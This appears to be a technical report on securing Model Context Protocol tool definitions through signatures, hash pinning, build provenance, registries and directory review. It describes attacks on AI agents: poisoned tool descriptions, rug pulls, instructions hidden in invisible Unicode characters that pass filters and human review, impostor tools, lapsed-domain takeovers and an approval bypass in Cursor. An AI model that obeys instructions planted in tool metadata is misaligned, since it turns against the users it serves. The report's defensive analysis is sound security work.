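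They also derive an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success:

P_attack ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

The first and last terms are the chances of forging a signature and of defeating the hash, and both are negligible at normal settings. In the middle term, ε is the uncertainty in the system's timing and T is how long a request stays valid. If ε is one second and T is five minutes, the term is 1/300, or about 0.3%, so almost all the remaining risk comes from timing. However, the formula shouldn't guide the choice of T, because a longer T lowers the limit even though it gives an attacker more time to reuse a captured request.

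| Design | Who signs | What the signature covers | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | The tool's provider, or an identity provider | Name, description, schemas, version, permissions | Not named |
| MCPS, tool signature | The tool's author | Name, description, input schema, author's origin | No |
| MCPS, message signature | The sender of the message | The whole message | Yes, in a tool list |
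| Jamshidi and colleagues | The operator's system | One tool call | No |
| *Tool Signing Specification v1* | Whoever holds the key | The whole definition | Yes |

The last column matters most for a host that uses `readOnlyHint` to skip prompts. ETDI and MCPS grew out of concern about tool poisoning, where the attack is in the description, and Sharif gives that as the reason for signing the description as well as the schema. But a false annotation can cause a host to skip a prompt without any malicious text.

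### Signing in the MCP standard

MCP has no signatures on tool definitions. The July revision does not add them, and as of late November 2026, no title in the Model Context Protocol list of accepted and final proposals referred to them. SEP-2787, a proposal that was not on that list, would sign records of tool calls. The developer vaaraio (2026) published code for it in May that separates the agent's claims about a call from facts the signer adds, such as the time, and from values computed from the call's arguments. Investigators could use such a record after an incident, but it would not link a publisher to an annotation.

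A2A, a related protocol that agents use to communicate with each other, lets a server sign the "card" that describes it. Signing the card and checking the signature are both optional, according to *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2.

Metere argues that MCP's maintainers would need to choose the format, because a signature in one company's format is useful only to hosts that have agreed to read it. Metere's system signs a statement about a server, including its publisher and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, but not its tool definitions. The system is in use, but Google's public MCP servers publish no such statement, so Metere had to build a way to bypass the check for them.

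### When the signed definition stays the same

Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against rug pulls and illustrate the danger with an invented tool called "Daily Wallpaper". A user approves version 1.0, which requests permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on the server. The tool is still labelled version 1.0, but it now searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the matching files.

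ETDI's procedure would let this through. Because the provider has not changed the definition, the signature still verifies, the version number and hash still match, and the client has no reason to ask the user again. ETDI catches a rug pull only if the provider also edits the definition, which a malicious provider can avoid doing.

Bhatt and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by including in the signed definition a hash of the underlying service's contract, which specifies the requests the service accepts and the form of its replies. If the provider changes the contract, the hash changes and the user has to approve a new version. But a wallpaper service can change what its code does without changing the requests it accepts or the pictures it returns. The provider also computes the hash itself, so the client learns of a contract change only if the provider reports it.

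Signing the code would work better for a local tool, because any edit to the signed package would invalidate the signature. But this fails if the program downloads more code while running, which *MCP-38* lists as a way to change behaviour without updating the main package.

Signature checks don't prevent a malicious publisher from signing false metadata. The developer of `sync_contacts` could sign the original definition, with its false read-only annotation, and every check described above would succeed. Sharif warns against treating a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, demonstrated the problem with working tools. One had a valid signature from a publisher whose key the host had pinned, meaning stored in advance as trusted. It read text from scanned documents as advertised, but also kept data from earlier calls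 and leaked it by hiding it in later requests to a permitted service.

Signing also doesn't correct honest mistakes, such as a description that doesn't match its tool's code. In the rule for skipping prompts, a signature lowers *p* by removing the risk that an outsider altered the declaration. The risk that the publisher was wrong or lying remains, and a host can estimate it only if it knows who the publisher is.

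### Whom a key identifies

Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, for free and under any name. A self-made key shows that whoever signed today's tool definition has the same key as whoever signed last month's. This can be useful to a host that has used the tool without trouble, but a publisher with a bad record can make a new key. In MCPS, a key vouched for only by its owner always gets the lowest of five trust levels, whatever level the owner claims.

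A key can instead stand for a domain. Before issuing a certificate, which is a signed statement that links a key to a name, the issuer asks the applicant to place a code on the website or in the domain's public records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. MCPS requires such a check for its two highest levels, and the highest also requires a security audit. A domain is informative when the user already knows it. The user can recognise the address-book company's own domain, but a stranger can register a similar-looking one for a few dollars and pass the same check.

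The issuer's signature has to cover the link between key and address, and the host has to check that link. Otherwise an attacker can copy a genuine certificate and present it from a different server. Metere found this kind of weakness in an earlier version of his own system while testing it with forged and misused statements. He then added a signed list of permitted addresses.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, ties signatures to accounts that developers already have. *ADR 011 Tool Signing*, a design note for Assay, describes how it would work for tool definitions. The developer logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google. A certificate authority called Fulcio then issues a certificate, which expires within minutes, linking the account to a temporary key. The developer signs the definition with that key, and a public log called Rekor records the signature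 and the certificate. The developer can then discard the key, which leaves no long-lived key to steal.

The host gets a statement that a particular account signed the definition. For `sync_contacts`, the statement might name an email address or a GitHub project. Sigstore also shifts the attacker's target from the signing key to the account, because an attacker who takes over the account can obtain a new certificate and sign whatever they like.

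Some certificate authorities check that an organisation legally exists before issuing a certificate in its name. Microsoft Windows uses these certificates to show users who published a program. Of the identities discussed here, a registered company is the most useful to someone seeking redress. The authority confirms that the company exists and that the applicant is connected to it, but not that the company is honest, and criminals can register companies too.

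The host needs to know which publisher identity to expect. A signature by "Contacts Tools Ltd" is no help to a user who doesn't know whether that company, the address-book service or a hobbyist is supposed to publish `sync_contacts`. The host has to get the expected name from outside the signed document, for example from the user, an employer's policy or a catalogue of servers.

### Transparency logs and build provenance

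A transparency log is a public list that the operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without detection. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root of the tree, stands for the entire list. Anyone can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For a log of about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

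If the developer of `sync_contacts` had to log every signed definition, the user who lost the telephone number would have the record they need. An honest developer could also discover a stolen account by watching the log for signatures they didn't make. But this detects misuse only after it happens, and only if somebody is watching. The log doesn't check whether declarations are true. Its operator could also show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive.

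Build provenance records how a package was made. Source code usually has to be built before users can run it, and the resulting package can contain code that was never in the public source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording and securing the build process. A provenance statement gives the hash of the finished package, the source repository and version it came from, and the build service that made it. SLSA defines three build levels above level 0. At level 1, the statement must exist; at level 2, a hosted build service must sign it; at level 3, the service must also keep builds from interfering with each other and prevent the build's own instructions from accessing the signing keys.

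Provenance lets a reviewer connect the package to readable code. A reviewer who finds the deletion in the source of `sync_contacts` can be fairly sure that the npm package contains it too. But provenance doesn't require anyone to review the source, and a build service will produce valid provenance for a tool with a false annotation.

The assurance is much weaker for a remote server, because the host never receives the program:

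| Evidence | What it shows for a local package | What it shows for a remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the definition | A keyholder approved this text | The same |
| Signature on the package | A keyholder approved these files, including the code | Nothing about the code now running |
| Entry in a transparency log | The signature is on public record | The same, for the definition only |
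| Build provenance | Which source and build service produced the package | Only what the operator claims to run |

An operator can publish the source, signature and provenance of one program and then run a different one. Special hardware can produce a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, which would partly solve this problem, but none of the designs compared above requires it. So the developer of a remote `sync_contacts` can add the deletion at any time without producing a new package for anyone to check.

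Even for a local package, provenance covers less of the installed code than a user might expect. An npm package typically depends on others, which npm fetches separately during installation. The provenance of `sync_contacts` would identify only the build that made its own package. Provenance for the dependencies would have to come from their publishers.

### Stolen and abused signing credentials

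Windows has the longest record of attackers seeking valid signatures. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș examined 325 signed malware samples and found that 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. In many cases criminals had stolen a software company's key. In others they had persuaded a certificate authority to issue a certificate by impersonating a real company or using a shell company. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. The samples show that each kind of identity check fails in practice, but not what share of signed programs is malicious, because they came from a search for abuse.

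The remaining 136 samples had malformed signatures, such as one copied from an unrelated legitimate program. A correct check rejects these immediately, but the researchers found that attaching a copied signature to known malware made some antivirus products miss it. A host that displayed a "signed" badge without fully verifying the signature would be vulnerable to the same trick.

The methods then changed. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues found in *Issued for Abuse* (2018) that by 2017 malware authors mainly bought certificates from underground vendors, and less often stole them or applied for them directly. Since 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep the keys for these certificates in secure hardware, which makes theft harder but does not stop someone from obtaining a certificate under false pretences. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that it had revoked more than 200 certificates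 that a criminal group had used to sign fake Teams installers.

Sigstore and build provenance avoid long-lived keys, but attackers have adapted to them. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. According to the project, the attacker submitted a code change from outside the project, and an automated workflow ran it without approval. The change planted malicious files in a cache shared with the project's release process. When the release process next started, code in those files took a temporary publishing credential from its memory and used it to upload the packages.

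The malicious versions had valid provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a user who checked it would have found the expected publisher. Reviewers would have found no malicious code in the source. SLSA level 3 prohibits one build from planting files in another's cache, but a provenance statement can't show that a build service or its configuration failed to prevent this.

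Provenance was more informative in an attack two months earlier on axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. The attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and uploaded two malicious versions directly. npm's registry signs every package it distributes, so both versions had valid registry signatures. But recent legitimate releases in the main version series had come from an automated build with provenance, and the malicious release in that series had none. An installer that required the usual provenance would have rejected that release but accepted the TanStack packages.

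## Pinning tool definitions by hash

A host can detect changes to a tool definition by storing its hash, called a pin, when the user approves it, then comparing the pin with the hashes of later versions. Pinning requires no keys, certificates or other help from the publisher, so it works even for unsigned definitions. MCP lets each host decide whether to pin. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that the protocol never forces a host to ask for approval again after a definition changes. A server can notify the host that its tool list has changed, but the notice only tells the host to fetch the new list.

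### Recording and comparing a hash

mcpseal, a free command-line program for pinning MCP tools, works in five steps:

1. It starts each server in the host's configuration, requests the tool list and hashes every definition.
2. It writes the hashes to a lock file, which a team can keep alongside its source code.
3. It changes the host's configuration so that the servers' messages pass through it first.
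4. Each time a server sends a tool list, it hashes the definitions again, forwards those that match and blocks those that don't.
5. It shows the user the old and new descriptions of a blocked tool, and the user can approve the new definition.

The comparison has to happen before the model reads the definition, because a poisoned description can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the host and the server for this reason. When a user adds a server, the program blocks all the server's tools and withholds their descriptions until the user reviews them. If the server later adds or changes a tool, the program blocks only that tool, but it blocks the whole server if the server's general instructions to the model change.

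Both programs rely on trust on first use. On first contact, the program has no earlier version to compare with, so it accepts whatever the server sends or asks the user to review it. It then treats later differences as suspicious. SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote computers, treats those computers' keys the same way. This approach can protect a user from an attack that begins after the first contact, but not from one that began earlier.

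A matching hash shows only that the definition is the same as the approved one. If the user approved the original definition of `sync_contacts`, with its false read-only annotation, the hash would match and the host would skip the confirmation every day.

A match doesn't identify the author either, since anyone who copies a definition gets the same hash. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed eight impostors alongside each real tool, with the same description but different behaviour. Programs that chose tools by their descriptions picked the real one about as often as they would by chance. A host should therefore store each pin with the server's address or launch command, so that an impostor can't use the real tool's approval.

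### Which fields the hash covers

Suppose the user approves the corrected definition of `sync_contacts`, with `readOnlyHint` set to false, and the developer later changes the hint back to true. A pin detects this only if the hash covers annotations. mcpseal hashes only the name, description and input schema, so the hash still matches, and a host that relies on the annotation stops prompting the user before the tool deletes contacts.

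Other programs have the same gap or a larger one. ai-tool-guard's *MCP* page describes a hash of only the name and schema, which would miss a poisoned description as well. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) found that mcp-scan, a security scanner from Invariant Labs, hashed only the description. Its developers removed pinning in version 0.4.6, and the program is now Snyk's Agent Scan. *Tool definition pinning*, the documentation of an adapter that sits between hosts and servers, lists the changes the adapter detects but doesn't mention annotations, and neither does Trail of Bits.

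| Program | What it compares | Detects a changed annotation |
|---|---|---|
| ai-tool-guard | Name, schema | No |
| mcp-scan, up to version 0.4.5 | Description | No |
| mcpseal | Name, description, input schema | No |
| Adapter in *Tool definition pinning* | Description, input schema, tools added or removed | Not documented |
| mcp-context-protector | Server instructions, tool descriptions, parameters, new tools | Not documented |

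Trail of Bits designed its program to stop tool poisoning, a concern that also shaped ETDI and MCPS. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 measured how much the choice of pinned fields matters. A pin that covered only what the approval dialog displayed caught 1 of 8 test cases.

Hashing the whole definition closes the gap, but then the host also asks the user about a new icon or a reworded title. A host can avoid this by hashing each field separately and deciding which changes to ask about. For annotations, the direction of the change matters. A host should ask when `readOnlyHint` changes from false to true, since that would remove a confirmation. It can apply a change from true to false immediately, because this only restores the confirmation.

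Ameur and colleagues propose a rule called SchemaCaps for deciding when a changed tool needs fresh approval. It suspends a tool if its annotations change to indicate more risk, but accepts changes that indicate less risk without asking the user. This suits their aim of detecting when a tool gains power that the user never approved. But a host that uses annotations to skip prompts also has to ask about changes that indicate less risk, or a publisher could turn off the prompts for its tool at any time by changing the annotations.

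### What hosts do when a definition changes

Several widely used programs keep a tool's approval in force after its definition changes. Ameur and colleagues built a server that altered a file-reading tool in the middle of a session. The tool kept its name and description, but its new input schema dropped a restriction on the files it could read and added a web address it could send data to. MCP's official Python and TypeScript SDKs both accepted the new definition and sent a call that only the new version allowed. An SDK from Vercel did the same unless the developer had turned on an optional check for changes.

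The researchers also read the source code of VS Code and the documentation of Claude Code, and concluded that both tie approvals to the tool's name. They could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. Because VS Code also doesn't ask for approval of tools marked read-only, a server could probably stop VS Code's prompts by changing one annotation after installation.

ChatGPT is stricter for companies that add their own servers. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator approves a server for a workspace, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs. The developer's later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. Administrators can compare the old and new versions of existing tools, and new tools stay off by default.

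For plugins in ChatGPT's public directory, OpenAI scans each published server daily and applies changes that pass automated checks, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. If a change to an existing tool fails the checks, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved metadata.

Freezing a definition keeps the tool usable, but it can preserve a mistake. Suppose a company approved the original `sync_contacts` and the developer then corrected `readOnlyHint` from true to false. If the snapshot includes annotations, ChatGPT would keep using the incorrect value until an administrator refreshed the list, and OpenAI does not notify administrators when a server needs review. A program that blocks changed tools would avoid this, but the user would lose the tool until they approved the correction.

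Developers who build their own agents can freeze tool definitions by copying them into their source code. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers* describes a program that makes these copies. The copied tools still call the original server, so the developer controls the tool definition the model receives but not what the tool does.

### Definitions, packages and dependencies

The code behind a local server's definitions consists of the publisher's package and its dependencies. A user can pin the definitions, the package and the dependencies separately, but pinning one does not prevent the others from changing.

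| What the user pins | How | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Hash of the text that the server sends | All the code |
| Package | Exact version, source commit or hash of the package file | The dependencies |
| Dependencies | Lock file with a hash for every package | Code that the program downloads while running, and outside services it uses |

For a remote server, the user can pin only the definition, because the code runs on the operator's machines. Afsar found that 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only remotely on 22 August 2026, up from 42.6% on 14 July.

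Pinning a local server's package can leave its dependencies free to change, though users often assume it fixes them too. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one fixed release of a server, but over five weeks that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library and the MCP developer kit.

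The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it. One community server's developers had supplied a lock file with a hash for every dependency, but uvx ignored it and chose versions afresh from the public Python registry whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Most launches reused an earlier environment, but for a server that started 162 times in a week, the workstation had still stored 19 builds of the same release. A definition pin would not have detected these changes unless one of them altered a tool's text.

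Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each new installation or build. The 35 servers are not a random sample, so the share may differ elsewhere. But the weakness comes from how the launcher and installation instructions work, so others who follow the same instructions should expect it too.

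An attacker who takes over a popular package can exploit this even if the server's publisher does nothing wrong. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of debug, chalk and 16 other npm packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that the compromised packages were indirect dependencies of the official TypeScript developer kit. Malicious releases are often available for only minutes or hours, so a computer that fetches new versions every couple of days has many more chances to install one than a computer that fetches only once.

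Corelight also tested a remedy, freezing five servers by choosing a fixed commit, installing once from a lock file with hashes, starting the program directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages always matched the list from the first day.

Frozen packages also miss security fixes. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that were important for security. Lagermann told Zorz that he checks his own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds any. Docker pins each MCP server in its catalogue to a commit, and AI and human reviewers examine new code before Docker updates the pin.

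Tools can also change their behaviour while the version stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools responded differently even though the server's version had not changed, three of them after a reinstallation. The changes may have been harmless, but a hash of the definition would not have detected any of them.

The researchers propose a way to pin a tool's behaviour. At approval, their system sends the tool a set of test inputs and records the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that change every time. Later it repeats some of the tests and compares the results. This works for tools whose effects show in their responses, but `sync_contacts` might return "Contacts updated" whether or not it had deleted any contacts, and testing it on a real address book could delete some.

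### How often a user would have to approve again

A pin protects users only if they, or someone they rely on, examine the changes it detects. Changes are hard to count from public records because, as *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out, the official registry keeps no versions of tool definitions.

The registry does hold a short description of each server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the registry over 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. Only 8.6% of the servers changed their description, and 24.8% changed any part of their entry. The most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes. New servers changed most, and among those Bharti could follow from their arrival, description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth.

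About 39 server descriptions changed per day across roughly 19,000 servers. At that rate, a user with 20 servers would see about 1.2 changes a month. But each description is a summary of the whole server in up to 100 characters, and Bharti stresses that a server can change all its tools without changing its summary. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a tool definition pin would raise an alarm.

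Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 local servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release's tool definitions with those in the next. Pinning the whole definition would have triggered prompts about 2,004 changes to existing tools and 907 new tools. Of the 2,004 changes, 807 affected only a description or title. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers it covers.

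These counts give a rough estimate for 20 servers. The 2,911 questions arose from 39 servers over 21 months, so the monthly load is

2,911 / (39 × 21) × 20 ≈ 71.

The load depends heavily on which servers the user has:

| Servers in the sample | Questions about existing tools per month, for 20 such servers |
|---|---|
| Official reference servers | 4 |
| All servers | 49 |
| Popular third-party servers | 139 |

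The estimate is probably too low for a user who installs every update, because it treats every server as if it had existed for all 21 months and the researchers examined at most 20 releases of each. But a few large servers raise the average. One server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a host could reasonably present that as one question. If a host combined all the changes in each update, the user would see at most 14 questions a month at the sample's pace of updates, although some would be long.

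If each of the 71 questions took 30 seconds, the user would spend about 36 minutes a month on them. They would also have to approve the original definitions. The servers in Afsar's sample averaged about 14 tools each, so 20 servers would have around 280. Trail of Bits warns that frequent alerts will lead people to miss signs of an attack or to stop using the program.

A host can prompt the user less often by ignoring changes that give a tool no new power. SchemaCaps compares the values that the old and new input schemas allow, and prompts only if the new schema allows something more. For example, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an argument in version 0.1.35 that lets the agent choose which program interprets a command. Calls written for the old version still worked, but a user who had approved commands for one interpreter had not approved the others,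 so SchemaCaps would prompt for this change. Across the whole sample, it would have prompted for 645 changes to existing tools instead of 2,004, or about 16 a month for 20 servers. It avoids many of these prompts by ignoring descriptions, so it would let a newly poisoned description through.

A team can also have one person review changes for everyone. Trail of Bits recommends central review by security engineers where servers change often. DataStax's *MCP trust* page describes a project that keeps its tool hashes in a lock file with the source code. A changed definition fails an automatic check, and a developer who intended the change has to commit a new lock file, which colleagues see in code review.

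### Approvals that did not cover what ran

A 2025 flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, shows why an approval needs to be tied to the contents of what the user approved. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that names MCP servers and gives the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but recorded the approval under the entry's name. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed that an attacker with access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with another. Cursor ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval. The researchers used this flaw to gain lasting remote control of a test victim's computer.

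They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now asks the user again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Pinning the tool definitions would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker's command runs before any server sends a definition. The host therefore has to pin the launch command too.

An approval can also fail because the user never sees part of the text. A host typically displays a definition once, for approval, and then gives it to the model in every later exchange. Rashidi notes that MCP doesn't require the displayed text to match what the model receives. Some Unicode characters are invisible, so a description can contain instructions that the model receives but a reviewer doesn't see.

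Rashidi tested eight ways of planting malicious instructions in tool metadata. All eight delivered the instructions to the model, and four got past a filter that searched for suspicious text. Only the one that used invisible characters evaded both the filter and human review. The results were the same with three independently developed server libraries, which suggests that the problem isn't a fault in any one library.

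A hash covers invisible characters as well as visible ones. If a tool description contains malicious instructions in invisible characters when the user first approves it, the user unknowingly pins them, and every later comparison succeeds. If the server adds them later, the hash changes, but the old and new descriptions may look identical on screen, so the user may assume the alarm is an error and approve the new version.

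To prevent this, a host needs to display every character it hashes and sends to the model. mcp-context-protector does this for control characters, which a server can use to hide text in a terminal window. During a review, the program replaces the character that starts each control sequence with the visible letters "ESC". A host could treat invisible Unicode characters the same way, or reject definitions that contain them. It should also display any annotation it uses to skip a prompt, so the user knows they are approving the annotation.

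## Registries and directories that list or review tools

A signature helps a host only if the host knows which publisher to expect, and pinning a tool definition protects a user only if the definition was sound when they approved it. A catalogue of servers could help with both problems. Some catalogues are registries, which record servers and who controls their names but review little or nothing. Others are reviewed directories, whose operators check servers before listing them.

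### How a publisher proves control of a name

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and its documentation still describes it as a preview. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. In *The MCP Registry*, Lebedel counted just over 23,700 listed servers on 20 August 2026. In the launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2025) described the listings as "self-reported information" for other catalogues to build on. They want hosts to read those catalogues rather than the registry itself.

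Every server's name begins with a GitHub account or an internet domain, with the parts in reverse order. The developer of `sync_contacts` could publish as `io.github.alice/contacts` or, with a domain of their own, as `com.example/contacts`. The Model Context Protocol authentication guide gives three ways to prove control of a name:

- Log in to GitHub, which gives the publisher names that begin with their account.
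- Add a public key to the domain's DNS records and sign a timestamp with the matching private key.
- Put the same public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain, and sign a timestamp in the same way.

Only owners of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Previously, any member could have published servers under that name or overwritten existing ones. For domains, the registry tries every valid key it finds in the DNS records, so a retired key keeps working until somebody deletes its record.

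The registry makes a second check on packages to stop people from listing another developer's package as their own. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* page, an npm package must include the server's registry name in its `mcpName` field. Python and Rust packages include the name in their README file, and container images include it as a label. Only someone who can release the package can add this text. Bundles, which are single files that hold a whole server, have no such marker. Instead, the publisher provides the file's hash, which the registry stores without checking, and hosts compare the hash with the file before installing it.

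A remote server has no package to mark. Lebedel explains that if the server's name is based on a domain, its address must be on that domain or a subdomain. A name based on a GitHub account does not guarantee any such link to the address. Vaquill's *The MCP Registry Is the New App Store for Legal AI* shows the record for the company's own server, which has a GitHub-based name and an address at vaquill.ai. The name alone does not show that the owner of the GitHub account also controls the domain.

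### What a registry record leaves out

A registry record lists the server's name, version and description, and where to get the package or reach the remote server. It contains no tool definitions and therefore no annotations. A record for the contacts server would show which account published it, but not that the server has a tool called `sync_contacts` or that the developer declared the tool read-only.

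Publishers could fill part of this gap themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, they can attach up to 4,096 bytes of their own metadata to each version, and they cannot edit it after publishing that version. A SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters, so a publisher could easily include the hash of a complete tool list. A user who had kept a copy of the list could then prove that the publisher had committed to those declarations. But the registry's rules don't require publishers to include a hash or hosts to look for one.

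The registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they keep servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. A false read-only annotation made through carelessness is a bug, so the server would stay. A deliberate one might count as malware, but somebody would have to notice and report it. Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, anyone who uses the data should "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

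When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry remove a server, they mark its record as deleted, and other catalogues can then drop it. This does not uninstall the server from anyone's computer. The registry's terms forbid developers from falsely implying an affiliation with another party, but the maintainers do not guarantee that listings are accurate or that servers are safe (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

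The official registry's maintainers expect the catalogues that copy its data to add reviews and security scans, but not all of them add much. When GitHub announced its MCP registry in September 2025, it said that servers from the official registry would appear there automatically, sorted by popularity and activity, with one-click installation in VS Code. A user who finds a server there could easily assume that GitHub has endorsed it.

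A verified name links a listing to an account or domain, but it does not identify anyone as responsible for claims about what the tool does.

### Expired domains and squatted names

An owner can also lose control of a name. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by a researcher at the security company OX Security, describes a study of 15,465 listings from five MCP registries. The listings pointed to 5,095 different hostnames. About 2.3% of these no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

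A new owner of such a domain would receive calls from every agent that still had the old server in its configuration, possibly with the users' login credentials. They could also pass the official registry's DNS check, because they would control the domain, and then publish a new version under the old name. Vaquill's October 2026 review left open whether the registry checks a domain again after publication. A repeated check could catch a domain that had lapsed, but not one that a new owner had already bought and set up.

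Pinning would not help if the new owner sent the same tool definitions as the old server, because both the address and the hash would match the user's stored approval.

Six hostnames are about 0.1% of the total, so a user is unlikely to come across one by chance. But an attacker can search for expired domains and buy the ones that still receive traffic. The six also include only those that had expired when OX looked.

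Impostors can also register lookalike names. Vaquill points out that anyone can create a GitHub organisation with a name close to a company's. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* notes that the registry's login checks do not stop typosquatting, which means registering a slight misspelling of a known name.

ClawHub is a catalogue of plugins for OpenClaw and other AI agents. As on npm, a plugin's name can begin with a scope such as `@openclaw/`, which appears to identify the organisation behind it. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reported that the company Manifold Security had found 23 plugins under ClawHub's two official scopes that belonged to unrelated accounts. ClawHub had not reserved those scopes for their owners across all the packages already published.

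Several of the plugins could do serious damage if their owners chose to. According to HEAL Security, some made payments without a person's involvement, and others ran commands on the user's computer. Even a harmless plugin under a squatted name is a risk, because its owner can later release a malicious update to users who think it comes from the official team. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and within two days ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and created a procedure for disputing names.

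The official MCP Registry is better protected against this because it derives the first part of a name from the publisher's login. Its earlier rule for GitHub organisations had a milder form of the same weakness, because it let ordinary members publish under the organisation's name.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of annotations

Some directories review the tools themselves. Anthropic's directory lists "connectors", which are remote MCP servers that people can add to its assistant, Claude. DirJournal counted 369 of them on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's directory lists plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and many of these plugins include a remote MCP server.

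Both companies require annotations. Anthropic wants a title on every tool, `readOnlyHint` set to true on tools that only read, and `destructiveHint` set to true on tools that modify or delete data. In Claude, tools marked read-only can run without a confirmation for each call, while tools marked destructive always prompt the user. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the submission portal flags any tool without these annotations. In an earlier help page, Anthropic named missing annotations as the most common reason for rejection, at 30% of cases.

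Such a rule can fix the problem Afsar found in the official registry, where most sampled tools had no annotations. It does not ensure that the annotations are true, because a publisher may enter whichever value the portal accepts to avoid rejection.

Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and write, such as a general `api_request` tool that lets the caller choose the type of request. No single value of `readOnlyHint` would be right for every call to such a tool. The publisher has to split it into a tool that reads and one or more that write, and can then annotate each correctly.

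OpenAI asks for more evidence. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, publishers first have to verify their identity, as an individual or a business, and use the verified name in the directory. OpenAI then imports the annotations from the server, and the publisher has to explain in writing why each value matches what the tool does. The explanation cannot replace the annotation, so calling a tool "functionally read-only" in the form does not change a `readOnlyHint` value that the server declares as false.

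In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quoted a notice from OpenAI rejecting a plugin because one or more annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour and the developer's name did not match the verified one.

OpenAI's catalogue comes closest, of those described here, to making an identifiable publisher accountable for a tool's declared effect. OpenAI keeps the publisher's verified name, a copy of the declaration and the publisher's written reasons for it. A user who lost a contact would need OpenAI's cooperation to use these records.

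### Three meanings of "destructive"

The two companies also define `destructiveHint` differently from each other and from MCP. In MCP's schema, a tool that only adds something is not destructive. Anthropic's rule covers tools that "modify or delete data". OpenAI's covers tools that can cause irreversible outcomes, including messages that the user cannot take back. If publishers follow each rule literally, some tools need different values in different places:

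| Tool | MCP schema | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a calendar entry | false | true | false |
| Sends an email | false | Unclear | true |
| Deletes a contact | true | true | true |

A server that sends every host the same definition of the calendar tool cannot meet both directories' requirements. A host that relies on someone else's review therefore needs to know which meaning the reviewer used.

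OpenAI's definition of `destructiveHint` is the most useful for `sync_contacts`. It requires the value true even if a tool causes irreversible harm only in some modes or through "indirect side effects", which clearly covers a sync that sometimes deletes entries. OpenAI also requires `readOnlyHint` to be false even for a tool that only writes logs or starts a job. It resolves the ambiguity in `openWorldHint` by treating a tool confined to a private account as closed, even if another company hosts the service.

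### How far reviewers test the declarations

Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. It selects some of the most useful connectors for a closer review, in which people test each tool. Connectors that pass receive a "Verified" label. Anthropic cautions that this label "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

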